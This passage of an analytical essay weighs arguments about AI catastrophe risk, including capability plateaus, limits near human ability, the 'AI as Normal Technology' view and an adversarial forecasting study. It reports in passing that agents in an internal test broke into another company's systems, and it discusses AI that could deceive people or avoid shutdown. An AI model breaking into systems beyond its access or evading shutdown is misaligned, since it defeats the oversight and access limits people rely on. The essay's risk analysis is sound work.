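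The end of a plateau could be abrupt, too. Suppose AI stalls because researchers are missing an idea, while the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing by 40% a year. After fifteen years, a dollar buys about 150 times as much compute, and whoever finds the idea can apply all of it at once. A plateau could also make competition worse. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety tests and still be ahead, but it loses that lead if its progress stalls and theirs doesn't.

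If the extra time halved Carlsmith's conditional risk, his total would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. If neglect and competition instead raised the conditional risk by half, the total would rise to 3.6%. The reasons to expect extra time to help seem stronger, but nobody has measured either effect.

### A ceiling near human ability

The S-curve objection would be much stronger if AI couldn't get far beyond human ability. Some sceptics argue that several limits apply at about human level. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and once they have absorbed it, further knowledge has to come from experiments. Even a much cleverer scientist running a drug trial would have to wait for the patients to respond. AI was able to surpass people at chess and Go by playing against itself because a computer can simulate those games perfectly, but a simulation of the real world is only as good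 as the knowledge its designers put into it.

Prediction is also limited in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, a forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more precise can predict only ten days further ahead. On this view, AI will end up like a brilliant person who remembers everything anyone has written, but it won't be able to outplan all of humanity.

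*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises another possible barrier, the frame problem. This is the difficulty of picking out what matters in a situation without working through an endless list of rules about what doesn't. If intelligence requires this ability, machines may still have thresholds to cross. Brookings also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, though developers can change their approach.

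The usual reply is that nothing we know of limits AI to human ability. Carlsmith writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the brain is constrained by its fixed number of cells, small energy supply and slow connections. People also differ a good deal in ability, and machines already outperform everyone at some tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees "no a priori reason" to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

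Supporters of this reply often cite speed. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), microprocessors work a million to a billion times faster than neurons. That comparison overstates AI's advantage, since a language model needs an enormous number of operations to produce a single word. A better point from the same paper is that an AI can copy itself perfectly, so developers could run a great many AIs even if no single one could outthink the best human.

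If a brain does about as much raw calculation as one H100 chip, as Cotra's estimate implies, the largest AI data centre of May 2026 would match about 760,000 brains. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* estimates that a brain does a thousand times more, 10^18 operations a second, which reduces the figure to 760. These figures don't measure how many useful AI workers the site could run, but even if each system's ability reached a limit, many systems working together could clearly do more than any one of them.

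The sceptics' point about experiments still holds, since even a million copies of an AI would have to wait for a drug trial to finish. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine or materials science, but much less reason to think that AI couldn't break into computer systems, deceive people or plan a campaign. These depend less on new scientific knowledge.

### Capability without power

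Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In an example from Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

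If they are right, even explosive growth in capability would change the world gradually. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, but the shift took a few decades and had only small effects on productivity.

*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes capability from power. It argues that people owe their power to their tools, not to raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense as a concept once we separate intelligence from power. A modern engineer can do far more than a Stone Age hunter with much the same brain. On this view, a very intelligent AI would have only the power that people let it have, and they can limit this with audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and by giving each system no more access than its job requires.

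This is the strongest case for low risk that doesn't depend on a plateau. It challenges Carlsmith's later premises, about whether deployed systems gain power and keep it, but not his first. Halving the probabilities he gives those two premises, 65% and 40%, would cut his total risk estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

But people are already giving AI systems tools, including internet access and the ability to write and run code, and have commercial reasons to extend their access. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later restatement, holds that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that better access controls would have prevented it, which is plausible. Still, slow adoption by law firms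 does not protect against an accident inside an AI company.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Carlsmith also thinks there will probably be no catastrophe. A convincing account of what will probably happen is compatible with a 5% chance of something much worse, so their essay doesn't refute his estimate unless it also shows that catastrophe is very unlikely.

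They don't predict a plateau either. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, and they don't claim that progress will stop there. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* takes Narayanan to expect a gradual path to AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. If that reading is right, he expects capability to grow more slowly but still reach a high level, and the disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether people will use the time well and stay in control.

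### Why sceptical and worried forecasters disagree

If people dismissed the risk mainly because they expected a plateau, we would expect them to doubt that powerful AI is coming, too. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing AI risk with eleven specialists who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group.

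| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one severe outcome by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI causes at least one severe outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

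The sceptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that powerful AI would arrive. Their median forecasts imply a risk of about 0.13% if it does, against 23% for the worried group. So these sceptics didn't base their low estimates on AI stalling below human level.

They did expect slow progress after that, since their median date for AI taking over from humans was 405 years later than the worried group's. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that machines would lag in physical skills, and that training data might run out. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%. The worried group thought AI could act through people and computer networks without robots.

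The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* presents the groups' estimates for the next thousand years, 30% and 40%, as evidence that they disagree less over long periods. Those estimates are for any severe outcome, defined as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, so they include outcomes milder than an existential catastrophe.

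The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 167 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for any severe outcome is less than five times theirs by 2100 and 1.3 times theirs over a thousand years. Most of the convergence therefore comes from counting milder outcomes, and the rest comes from the longer period.

The long-range numbers are also rough. The sceptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for 2200 to 3023. These add up to almost 40%, yet their overall figure is 30%. This can happen because the researchers took a separate median for each question, but it means the ten-point gap between the groups can't support strong conclusions.

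The worried group put a 35% probability on the harm happening before 2100 and about 4% on it happening in the nine centuries after, while the sceptics put most of their probability after 2100. For the sceptics, slower change mostly postpones the harm. One of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The participants also disagreed about whether fast growth is dangerous. The researchers asked how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four thought it would be unchanged. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Their answers reflected what the growth would be evidence of as much as what it would cause, so the split doesn't show that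 slowing AI down would be useless.

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's views. The most useful question they found for narrowing the gap between them was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Forecasts about many other AI capabilities mattered less.

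A commenter on the Institute's summary considers the worried group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records an "extremely strong signal" against the group. That failure would be stronger evidence if superforecasters hadn't badly underestimated AI progress in the Institute's earlier tournament. The study was also small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

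The two groups started from different assumptions about which outcome needs explaining. The sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many separate things went wrong, and that such long chains of events are rare. The worried group thought people could survive alongside something much more intelligent only if many things went right, which they considered just as unlikely.
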